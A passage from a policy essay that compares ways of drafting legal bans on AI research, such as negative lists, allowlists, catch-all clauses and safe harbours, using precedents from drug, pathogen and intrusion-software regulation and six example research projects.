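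The blanket ban also interfered with the older lists. In December 2016 the government's scientific advisers recommended a temporary listing for etizolam and some other drugs. The minister refused, because moving them to the temporary list would have made it legal to possess them in prison. The drugs stayed under the blanket ban until permanent listings took effect in June 2017. An AI law that combines a general ban with emergency listings should therefore specify that a listing adds to the general ban's restrictions without removing any of them.

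Court cases over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, tested both the definition and the exceptions. Some sellers argued that it was exempt as a medicine because hospitals use it for pain relief. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that canisters made for non-medical purposes and sold purely for recreation were not medicines, and in 2018 that the gas was psychoactive. The share of adults under 60 who had used it was about 2.3% in both 2013/14 and 2017/18. In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list, against its advisers' recommendation, and made possession a crime.

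Poppers, liquids that people inhale for a brief rush, raised the question of whether indirect effects on the brain count. They widen blood vessels, and the government's advisers concluded in March 2016 that they fall outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. The government agreed. But in the 2018 nitrous oxide case the Court of Appeal reasoned that indirect effects can count, which made the legal status of poppers uncertain again. A ban on research that "advances" superintelligence would raise the same problem with work on chips or data, which advances AI only through what other people do with it.

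The Act exempts health care and approved scientific research. The Home Office knew of no harm to either and had not needed to change the exceptions. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a count of projects that scientists delayed or abandoned would be.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A molecule has a fixed structure, so two competent laboratories that test the same powder should find the same compound. A chemist can then check that compound against the fentanyl definition by comparing two diagrams. AI methods have no standard diagram. Programmers can write the same method in ways that look unrelated, and nearly identical programs may differ in the one line that matters.

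Drugs also differ from training methods because sellers have to supply a drug again each time someone takes it. Britain could therefore reduce use by closing shops, even though the compounds still existed. Once a training method has been published or leaked, people can keep using it without a supplier. The number of British adults using new drugs fell by 41%, which is a substantial success for a drug law. But if a research ban persuaded the same share of people working on a dangerous method to stop, the others might still finish and publish it.

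The shops are a more useful guide. Businesses that traded openly mostly obeyed before police arrived, and large AI companies would probably do the same because they are easy to find and have much to lose. Small groups working on unmonitored chips would behave more like the street dealers.

The evidence on legitimate research is the least applicable to a ban on AI research. Drug laws can exempt laboratories because most of the harm comes from people taking the drugs, whereas such a ban forbids the laboratory work itself. Its regulator would also have no seizures or hospital admissions to count. If papers on a banned method became rarer, researchers might have abandoned the method or only stopped publishing.

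## Who bears the uncertainty

Researchers who cannot tell whether a project is legal may drop it without telling anyone, and no court or agency will record the loss. Others will hire a lawyer, wait for an official answer, or go ahead and hope the project is legal. Who bears the uncertainty depends on how the law draws the boundary and who has to prove which side a project falls on.

### Rules, standards and deterrence

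A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to predict what a court would decide and the court then has to decide it.

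Negative lists and allowlists are rules in this sense, and a catch-all clause based on purpose or effect is a standard. Suppose a good list of forbidden training methods would cost the regulator $20 million, while a catch-all clause would cost each research team $10,000 in extra legal advice. The list is cheaper overall if more than 2,000 teams need advice. But the regulator would pay for the list and the teams would pay for the legal advice, so a government short of money might choose the clause even if 5,000 teams would spend $50 million in total.

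The comparison favours rules for frequent conduct, such as routine work on training efficiency, and standards for rare events, such as an advance on the scale of the transformer.

Unclear laws also change what people do. In a simple model, a researcher goes ahead with a project if

*V* > *p* × *F*

where *V* is what the project is worth to the researcher, *p* is the chance of punishment as the researcher sees it, and *F* is the penalty expressed in money. Take a harmless project worth $20,000 to the researcher in pay and career prospects. The penalty is either a fine of $500,000 or a prison term that the researcher would give $3 million to avoid.

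| Perceived chance of punishment | Expected cost of the fine | Expected cost of prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000, so the researcher proceeds | $30,000, so the researcher stops |
| 10% | $50,000, so the researcher stops | $300,000, so the researcher stops |

The fine deters the researcher once the perceived chance passes 4%, but prison deters them at about 0.7%. Hardly anyone reading a vague clause could rule out a chance that small. Most people also fear prison more than an expected-value calculation allows for, which strengthens the deterrent. If the project would have saved hospitals $1 million, the hospitals lose that too, although the researcher never counted it.

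The same clause can fail to stop a dangerous project. If a company expects to gain $100 million from forbidden work and sees a 10% chance of a $500 million fine, its expected penalty is only $50 million, so it goes ahead. The threat of prison might deter its managers, which is one reason the AI bills include long sentences, but it would frighten the harmless researcher even more.

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) explains why a little vagueness in a rule tends to make people too cautious, while a great deal may make them too bold. People who are unsure where the line is can lower their risk by staying further away from it. If cutting an experiment short costs a researcher $2,000 but lowers the chance of a $500,000 fine from 3% to 2%, the cut reduces the expected fine by $5,000 and is worth making even if the full experiment was legal. But if the clause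 is so vague that the cut would barely affect the verdict, the researcher has little reason to make it. The chance that people who cross the line will escape punishment also weakens the threat.

Large companies often lobby for clear rules, and will even accept less favourable ones to avoid vagueness. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. A company that has already found its best compromise between profit and caution gains little by adjusting it slightly, but a higher chance that the regulator will object harms it directly. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they link this harm to targeted enforcement, in which regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations.

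Companies can also reduce their uncertainty by paying for legal advice. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, while clearer law tends to increase it. A large AI laboratory whose lawyers had handled fifty earlier inquiries would know fairly well how far it could go, unlike a doctoral student reading the same clause for the first time.

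### Fair notice and the burden of proof

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, or that leaves police and prosecutors free to choose whom to punish. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause on these grounds. The clause was part of a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court had already tried to interpret the quoted clause in four earlier cases.

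The main problem was that judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court did not question laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to actual conduct. An AI law that banned "research of a kind likely to advance superintelligence" would face the same objection, because a court would have to imagine typical research of that kind. A clause about what a particular experiment was likely to do would be less open to that objection.

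European human rights law also requires criminal laws to be foreseeable, but people may have to make some effort to understand them. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a licence argued that the definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction. It held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals should take special care in assessing the risks of their work. An AI clause could pass this test even if researchers had to pay lawyers to interpret it.

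The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new optimiser would save a forbidden amount of computation at frontier scale. A prosecutor who must prove the saving beyond reasonable doubt will fail, and so will a regulator who must show in a civil court that it is more likely than not. But if, to get a licence, the inventor has to show that the chance is negligible, the regulator will refuse. The public bears the risk that the optimiser does save that much in the first two cases, while in the third the inventor may be denied a licence for one that doesn't.

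Lawmakers can also split the burden, as the British draft does by presuming a substantial risk in some cases and leaving the accused to rebut that presumption. Even a defendant who is sure to win must first go through an investigation, perhaps without a job or access to a laboratory.

### From fifteen pathogens to any pathogen

American policy on dangerous pathogens has moved from a short list toward a broad test of consequences. The policy controls federal funding and creates no new crimes, so researchers risk their grants and careers but not prison.

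The policy began with two papers on making a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Officials eventually allowed both papers to be published. In March 2012 the government required a review of federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), officials could respond with a plan to reduce the risk or, if that was not enough, classify the research or end its funding.

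Funding agencies first checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found only a handful that needed special attention (Medical Xpress, 2014). From 2015, scientists also had to alert their employers to worrying projects, and universities had to evaluate those projects or risk losing federal money. The list kept this burden small. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that all 15 agents were already under federal security rules, so the scientists who worked with them were used to such assessments.

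In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, officials paused funding for a type of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research, and its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* applied the pause to projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air. NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

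Restrictions can affect research that their wording doesn't cover. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Andrew Pekosz describes having to halt all laboratory work on seasonal flu, perhaps because grant reviewers misunderstood it. When another virologist, Seema Lakdawala, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses in 2017, university safety officers believed the viruses were on the federal list and brought police to confiscate them. Lakdawala hired a lawyer and says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university maintains that it followed proper procedures. She now avoids some experiments that might matter for public health.

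The pause on gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when a committee in the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals. Scientists had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours strict oversight, objected that scientists could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets. An AI laboratory could do the same by defining its research question so that only a restricted method would answer it.

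The committee reviewed four projects before the framework ended, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. It approved two after asking for changes. The 2014 pause had stopped both, and NIH released their money in 2019. The committee refused to fund the risky parts of the other two. The department's account contradicts Reason (2025), which reported that the committee let almost all projects proceed unmodified.

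One research team described its experience of the review to Undark. The team applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened form of the virus that causes Covid-19. Its members thought the project needed no special review, but NIH overruled them. They had no template for the documents, which took hundreds of hours to prepare. The committee refused the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. One member of the team said scientists in the field "have no idea what's allowed and what's not".

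In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a replacement that covered more than 100 agents and nine experimental effects, and had a separate category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Although the list was longer, Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus and called them "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, after universities had spent a year preparing, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace them.

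The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any pathogen or toxin. It kept the seven effects from 2012 and added that the research could have significant consequences for society. NIH (2025) told grant holders to examine their own work by 30 June and accepted no requests for exceptions.

NIH's experts then disagreed with their superiors about the boundary. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify and removed those they judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called this judgment inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, says the order added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that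 NIH reviewers had considered safe.

NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can usually treat. All 40 were still suspended in September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese). If 29 of them had been the intended targets and the other 11 harmless, those 11 would already have lost more than a year.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It forbids federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven effects. A new independent body must review research that might fall within that definition, and the review should normally take no more than 90 days.

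Scientists must now state in writing whether their own proposals meet either definition, after considering risks that the policy describes as "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." Their university must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to "recognize and report" the danger can lose up to five years of federal funding, so even an honest mistake may end a career.

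The policy helps somewhat with borderline cases by explaining that research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood. But the definition of research that needs review uses the phrase "could potentially result in", which a cautious university may read as covering more research. The policy also sets two deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 180 days in one passage and 120 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopts the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November, and keeps suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. ASPR's page has a space for reviews under the policy but lists none.

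Lipsitch thinks the new policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Most of the evidence of this effect comes from the affected scientists, and nobody has counted the proposals they were discouraged from writing. But NIH's dispute over its own list shows that even specialists find the definition hard to apply.

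Godbold and colleagues show that labels would be a poor substitute. Of 20,099 papers that mentioned "gain of function" in the title or abstract, most dealt with human genes in subjects such as cancer. Only 145 seemed to concern the dangerous kind of research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentaries. They also found 62 papers in which scientists gave a microbe a disease-related ability from another species. An inspector searching for the phrase would miss all but a dozen of them.

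### The controls on intrusion software

Computer security researchers had a similar experience with a list. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. They wanted to stop companies such as the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team from supplying governments that spied on journalists and dissidents.

The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside. The states controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

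Security researchers objected that this described their ordinary work. To prove that a flaw is real, they often write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to run instructions from outside. Explaining the exploit to a foreign software company might then count as exporting controlled technology. Publishing the explanation would be exempt, so the law favoured publishing over telling the company privately, even though publishing before the company had fixed the flaw would help criminals.

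In May 2015 BIS, the American export-control agency, proposed requiring licences for these items everywhere except Canada. BIS said it would not control exploits themselves, but critics saw no practical way to discuss an exploit without sharing the technology behind it. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences, some just so that its engineers could talk to foreign colleagues. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never put the proposal into effect.

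Other countries had already adopted the controls. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal complications, after spending more than $1 million on legal research, according to the contest's organiser. A student at Northumbria University left some exploits out of a published dissertation, partly because of the controls and partly because of the university's ethics rules. The student had to guess what the law meant, without the legal research that HP could afford.

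The United States failed to get the technology control removed in 2016, but in 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology that people share when they report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule added a broad licence exception, but exporters can't use it for some destinations and government customers, or if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The rule therefore combines a list, carve-outs and an end-use test.

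The 2017 exemption worked because reporting a flaw is easy to recognise and has an obvious recipient, the company that can fix it. An AI law could similarly protect people who report a dangerous training method to the regulator. A general exemption for "safety" research would be far easier to abuse.

### When uncertainty may be worth its cost

Supporters of a halt can favor a vague clause even if they accept that it will stop harmless work. Suppose it deters 1,000 harmless projects, each worth $1 million to society, along with one that might lead to a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, or roughly a year of the world's output. The harmless projects add up to $1 billion, so the clause's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the dangerous project had more than one chance in 100,000 of causing the catastrophe. People who fear human extinction would put the loss far higher, so for them an even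 smaller chance would justify the clause.

A vague boundary also leaves evaders unsure exactly where to stop. A laboratory can aim for 19% if a law forbids savings of 20% or more, but a careful laboratory may not risk even 10% if the law forbids "substantial" savings.

The calculation depends on the clause stopping the dangerous project, and a vague clause may do that badly. Its vagueness weighs most on students and small groups who cannot afford legal advice. A company with much to gain may treat an uncertain fine as a business cost, and its lawyers will gradually learn where the limit is. Lawmakers could often get the same safety margin with a clear but stricter limit, for instance by forbidding savings of 10%. Either approach would block some harmless projects, but a clear limit would let researchers know which ones.

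Fear of prosecution can also keep a regulator from getting the information it needs. Someone who discovers a dangerous method by accident has good reason to hide it if reporting it means admitting a possible crime. Uncertainty about what a ban covers is therefore easier to defend if the consequence is an order to stop rather than a prison sentence, and if researchers can get a binding answer before they begin.

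The table compares the designs without safe harbours and assumes criminal penalties for violations. The catch-all row covers clauses based on purpose or effect, and the notice row covers clauses that apply only after an official warning. Every design also has a downside for the public, which has no column in the table.

| Design | Regulator | Large AI laboratories | Universities | Individual researchers |
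|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative list | Has to foresee dangerous methods and keep the list current | Pay lawyers to compare projects with the entries; may lose work when the list grows | Bear little cost outside listed subjects | Can usually check a project first; may have to change subject after a new listing |
| Allowlist | Has to define the field and clear a possible backlog of applications | Wait for approval and disclose secrets, but can work on other projects meanwhile | Wait with fewer staff to prepare applications; grants may run out | May lose a year or more of a short contract or doctorate |
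| Catch-all clause | Writes little in advance, but has to prove purpose or effect later | Pay for advice and records; can afford to test the boundary | Have to judge doubtful projects and may forbid them to protect themselves | Risk prison over a prediction they may be unable to make |
| Official notice | Has to find and assess projects before they do harm | May lose a large investment when a notice arrives | May have to halt funded projects and reassign staff | May lose unfinished work, but can't be prosecuted for what they did before the notice |

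## Six research projects tested under each design and under combinations

The designs are easier to compare when each has to deal with the same research. Three short clauses can represent them. The negative list reads:

> No person shall conduct research on optimisers for language models, on training language models with less data, on training one language model at several sites, or on the design of more efficient AI chips.

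The allowlist names permitted subjects:

> No person shall conduct artificial intelligence research except research on medicine, on biology or on detecting faults in existing models.

The catch-all clause depends on effect:

> No person shall conduct research that the person knows, or has reason to know, is likely to make general-purpose AI systems significantly more capable or cheaper to train.

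Below, a clause "catches" a project if it forbids the work and "misses" it if it leaves the work lawful, whether or not that result is good.

### The projects

The optimiser project improves Muon, which adjusts each proposed update to a model so that the update is equally strong in every direction. This requires the polar decomposition, an operation that numerical analysts have studied for decades. In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) devised a faster way to approximate it. With their method, Muon trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to a loss of 3.340, compared with 3.398 using an earlier approximation. They took Muon's update rule as given and worked only on the decomposition, so they could truthfully present the project as numerical analysis.

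The protein model, HyPLM-Flash from the Chinese company Tencent, learns by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026) found in *HyPLM Technical Report* that it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as two models of similar size that had trained on 5.5 and 8.5 times as much data.

The interpretability project studies what happens inside a model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect false statements by Google's Gemma 3 from the model's internal activity. They then used similar probes to reward the model for retracting or correcting its mistakes. With the probes also checking its answers, the new model was 58% less likely to state falsehoods. Scoring a correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the larger AI model that had supplied the original grades.

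The same work includes a search at answer time, in which the model writes 32 possible corrections and the probes pick the best. Suppose a company adds this step to its chatbot as a product feature, without changing the model's parameters.

For the hospitals, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter language models on clinical notes from several institutions without pooling the notes (*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*). Each site trained a small add-on to the model and sent only that to a central server. This cut the data sent by 98.5% compared with sending the whole model.

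The software that runs HyPLM-Flash can serve as a test case in place of a compiler. A compiler for AI chips turns a model into instructions for the chip, and often merges steps so that the chip fetches data from memory fewer times. Lin and colleagues wrote merged steps like these themselves and used less precise arithmetic. Their software processes proteins 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as the standard software for similar models on the same chip.

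### Results under the three clauses

Each cell gives the result and the word or phrase that decides it. Where the result is unclear, the cell also lists who would have to settle it, though the researcher still has to make the first guess.

| Project | Negative list | Allowlist | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser published as numerical analysis | Unclear: "optimisers" (court) | Unclear: "artificial intelligence" (regulator) | Unclear: "likely" (court) |
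| Data-efficient protein model | Unclear: "language" (court) | Missed: "biology" | Missed: "general-purpose" |
| Interpretability that cuts training cost | Missed: "data" | Unclear: "detecting" (regulator) | Caught: "cheaper" |
| Distributed training for hospitals | Caught: "several sites" | Missed: "medicine" | Unclear: "cheaper" (court) |
| Answer-time search as a product feature | Missed: "training" | Unclear: "research" (regulator) | Unclear: "significantly" (court) |
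| Compiler for AI chips | Missed: "design" | Missed: "biology" | Unclear: "reason to know" (court) |

Tencent calls HyPLM-Flash a "protein language model", and the model uses the same kind of network as language models for text. If the law defined a language model as one that handles text, the negative list would not cover HyPLM-Flash. Without a definition, a court would have to decide whether protein sequences are a language.

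The catch-all clause does not cover the protein model, HyPLM-Flash, because Lin and colleagues used methods such as Muon from work on language models and introduced no new general method. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) likewise cut the cost of training a protein model by adopting modern components. The clause would cover a team's work if the team invented a general optimiser while working on proteins. The British draft might cover HyPLM-Flash because Tencent's AI research agent, Hyra 2.0, trained it. A British court might have to decide whether the agent was doing automated AI research.

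It is unclear whether the catch-all clause would cover the optimiser, because a test on GPT-2 can't show whether the gain would last in a frontier model. The new approximation lowered the loss by 1.7%, which could be worth roughly a third of the compute at the ratio that Qiu and colleagues give.

Prasad and colleagues would find it harder to deny knowing about a saving. Their ninetyfold figure covers only the cost of scoring corrections, one part of the cost of training. But they propose the method for training models on tasks that are now too expensive to grade, so it is likely to make models either cheaper to train or more capable.

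Other interpretability results are less clear. An induction circuit is a group of components that lets a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) built one by hand into an untrained model. After 30 million words of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for an ordinary model. The advantage probably fades, because ordinary models soon form the circuit themselves. A model that received its circuit through earlier training on English was about 30% ahead at one point, but only about 4% ahead after 100 million words. A court would have to decide whether an advantage that mostly disappears makes training "cheaper".

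The negative list covers the hospital project whatever its purpose, and how much harm this does depends on the task. Li and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they found connections between items in clinical notes. On one set of notes, models each trained at a single site averaged 0.648, while a model trained across two sites scored 0.860. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from using several sites' data to predict complications in intensive care. Pooling the data of three health systems raised the average score only from 0.810 to 0.816, and training across sites without pooling came close to that. Local models became competitive once a hospital had about 3,000 examples, so in this case a ban would mainly hurt small hospitals and new ones.

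Burkhart and colleagues trained a model that is designed like a language model but reads coded hospital events, such as a blood test or a transfer to another ward. As with the protein model, it would therefore be unclear whether the word "language" in the list covers it.

### Changing only the description

Suppose, to test whether each design resists relabeling, that each team keeps its code, experiments and results but describes its project differently. Each new description is also true. Some make the project sound more like AI research, and one makes it sound less like AI research.

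| Project | New description | Negative list | Allowlist | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | A faster optimiser for language models | Unclear → caught | Unclear → caught | No change |
| Protein model | An encoder for amino-acid sequences | Unclear → missed | No change | No change |
| Interpretability | Cheap rewards for reinforcement learning | No change | Unclear → caught | No change |
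| Hospitals | Fine-tuning one language model at several sites with little data traffic | No change | Missed → caught | No change |
| Answer-time search | A search method that makes models more capable | No change | Unclear → caught | No change |
| Compiler | Software that doubles the speed of AI chips | No change | Missed → unclear | No change |

Five results change under the allowlist, two under the negative list and none under the catch-all clause. These counts illustrate how the wording works, but six hand-picked projects are too few to measure how often relabeling would succeed. Another drafter could also easily change the results, for instance by adding answer-time search to the negative list.

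The allowlist does badly because it names subjects, and the subject of a general method depends largely on how people present it. The work by Li and colleagues is both medical research and research on training language models. An allowlist of techniques, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would be harder to get around because inspectors could compare the training code with the permitted methods.

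The negative list works best where it names something physical. A project that trains a model at several sites still does so even if nobody mentions hospitals. By contrast, Tencent could remove the doubt about whether the list covers its protein model just by dropping the word "language".

The catch-all clause passes partly because four of its six results are unclear under both descriptions. An even vaguer clause would be just as stable but give researchers no guidance. A description can also be evidence of what a team knew. Engineers who write only about proteins could say they had no reason to expect their software to help general-purpose AI, but engineers who advertise faster AI chips could not. In the second case, the court would have to consider the word "train" instead, because the software speeds up models that are already trained.

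The optimiser project has a real counterpart. While Amsel and colleagues were working on their method, Grishina, Smirnov and Rakhuba (2025), in *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials*, independently derived the same formula for the simplest version. Their title mentions neither Muon nor AI, and they also apply the method to a different kind of optimisation. An official who sorted papers by title would probably send only the one by Amsel and colleagues to the AI regulator. Grishina and colleagues also note that the formula matches one Chen and Chow published in 2014, ten years before Muon, so no description of that earlier work could have warned a regulator about its use in Muon.

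### A list with a catch-all that needs official notice

The first combination keeps the negative list and adds this sentence:

> The catch-all clause binds a person only after the regulator has told that person in writing that it applies.

The regulator could now stop the interpretability project, the answer-time search and the compiler, none of which the list covers. It could also stop the optimiser without asking a court whether a method for polar decomposition is an "optimiser".

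The regulator might have very little time to act. All the experiments by Fittschen and colleagues took about 250 hours on a single chip, and a machine with eight such chips could finish them in about 31 hours. Tencent has already released HyPLM-Flash and its software, so a notice could stop further work but not the use of what is public. The two groups that found the same formula would each need a notice, and neither notice would remove the 2014 version from libraries. The company with the chatbot feature might never publish anything that would alert the regulator.

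As with any notice rule, the regulator has to find projects and predict their effects. Researchers whose projects are not on the list risk losing work rather than going to prison. The hospitals gain nothing, because the list still forbids their project. The protein team still has to guess what "language" means, unless the regulator also gives binding answers about the list.

### An allowlist for large training runs and a list for small ones

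The second combination divides research by compute, with an allowlist of techniques where the draft treaty has one:

> A training run above 10²² operations may use only methods on the approved list. Below that level, the negative list applies.

The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text or other data the model reads. The GPT-2 test of the new optimiser therefore took about 6 × 774 million × 1 billion, or 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. The inventors would be subject only to the negative list, including the doubt about how it treats "optimisers". A developer could use their method in a large run only if it were on the approved list.

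Even then, the wording of the entry matters. Amsel and colleagues describe their method as a "drop-in replacement" for earlier approximations, and Muon's update rule stays the same. If the entry were just "Muon", the new version would probably be allowed. An entry could instead give the exact formula, such as the earlier version's 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. An inspector who read the code would then catch a different formula, however the developers described it. But developers would have to apply for every small adjustment, and the regulator would have to answer every application.

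The protein models show a problem with the threshold. HyPLM-Flash falls below it, having taken 2.8 × 10²¹ operations to train, so it needs no approval. The two models whose performance on mutations it matches took about 1.5 × 10²² and 2.1 × 10²², so their developers would have needed approval. A team can therefore avoid the stricter rule by training more efficiently, which is the kind of progress a halt is meant to limit in general-purpose AI.

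The method of counting can also decide which rule applies. For an older protein model, ESM-2 650M, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, but its developers estimated 1.6 × 10²² from how long their chips ran. Only the second figure is above the threshold. Scher and colleagues specify how to count operations of different precision, but not how developers should estimate the total. A drafter also has to say whether the count for fine-tuning includes the operations used to train the original model. Scher and colleagues count later training separately, and set a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

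This combination misses the answer-time search because the company does not train anything. Scher and colleagues are unclear about whether their ban would cover similar work. Their definition of frontier methods excludes it, but they write in their notes on restricted research that the ban should cover better algorithms for running models. A drafter who wanted to cover the search would have to add an entry for it to the negative list.

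The compiler is also not banned, and it weakens the threshold. Faster software shortens a training run without reducing the number of operations in it. Software that doubled training speed would let the draft treaty's largest unmonitored cluster reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about fifty weeks instead of a hundred.

The burden shifts mainly to companies that train large models and to the officials who approve their methods. But the hospitals would be worse off than a large company. A model with eight billion parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 200 billion tokens, far more than a few hospitals' notes contain. The hospitals would therefore stay under the negative list, which has no exceptions, while a company above the threshold could ask the regulator to approve the same method. The drafter should let small projects apply for permission too.

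The combination makes secret research less useful. In the reviews of large runs that Scher proposes, an inspector who found an unapproved method could stop the run without proving who had invented it or why, but only if the run used monitored chips.

### A catch-all with safe harbours for safety and medicine

The third combination starts from the catch-all clause and protects two kinds of work:

> The catch-all clause does not apply to interpretability research or to research on patient care.

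Prasad and colleagues could continue the project that the clause alone would forbid. The hospitals would no longer have to wonder whether sending less data makes training "cheaper". Fittschen and colleagues could study their circuit without predicting how long its advantage would last. The protein model would remain lawful because it is not general-purpose. The developers of the optimiser, the answer-time search and the compiler would still have to predict how a court would rule.

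But the result again depends on how the project is described. If Prasad and colleagues described their work as cheap rewards for reinforcement learning, the clause would catch it. If Li and colleagues described their method without mentioning patients, its status would again be unclear. Before the safe harbours were added, such changes in description did not alter the results under the catch-all clause.

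Laboratories could use the protection for interpretability to work on better training without lying, because researchers in that field openly hope to improve training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using an understanding of models to choose better training data and devise cheaper training methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, has a section on efficient training. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction circuits to the training examples that helped them form. They then generated similar examples, which made the circuits form sooner in models of several sizes. This is real interpretability research, and a company that only wanted cheaper training could do the same work.

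A better safe harbour would protect the researcher without freeing every use of the result:

> A person researching interpretability or patient care commits no offence by finding a way to reduce training costs, provided that they report it and do not publish it or use it outside the project without permission.

Prasad and colleagues could then keep training Gemma to correct false statements, but would need permission to use the same rewards to teach a model other skills. The hospitals could train their model together, but could not publish a general training method that came out of it. Li and colleagues have released their code for other institutions to use, but under the safe harbour, a hospital that wanted the code might have to wait for the regulator to approve its release.

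The first version of the safe harbour moves the risk to the public, who would be exposed to any dangerous method developed as safety or medical research. The second moves some of it back to the protected researchers, who have to report savings and wait for permission to share them. Under both versions, the regulator has to decide which projects qualify, and people in fields the safe harbour doesn't name, such as compiler engineering, face as much uncertainty as before.
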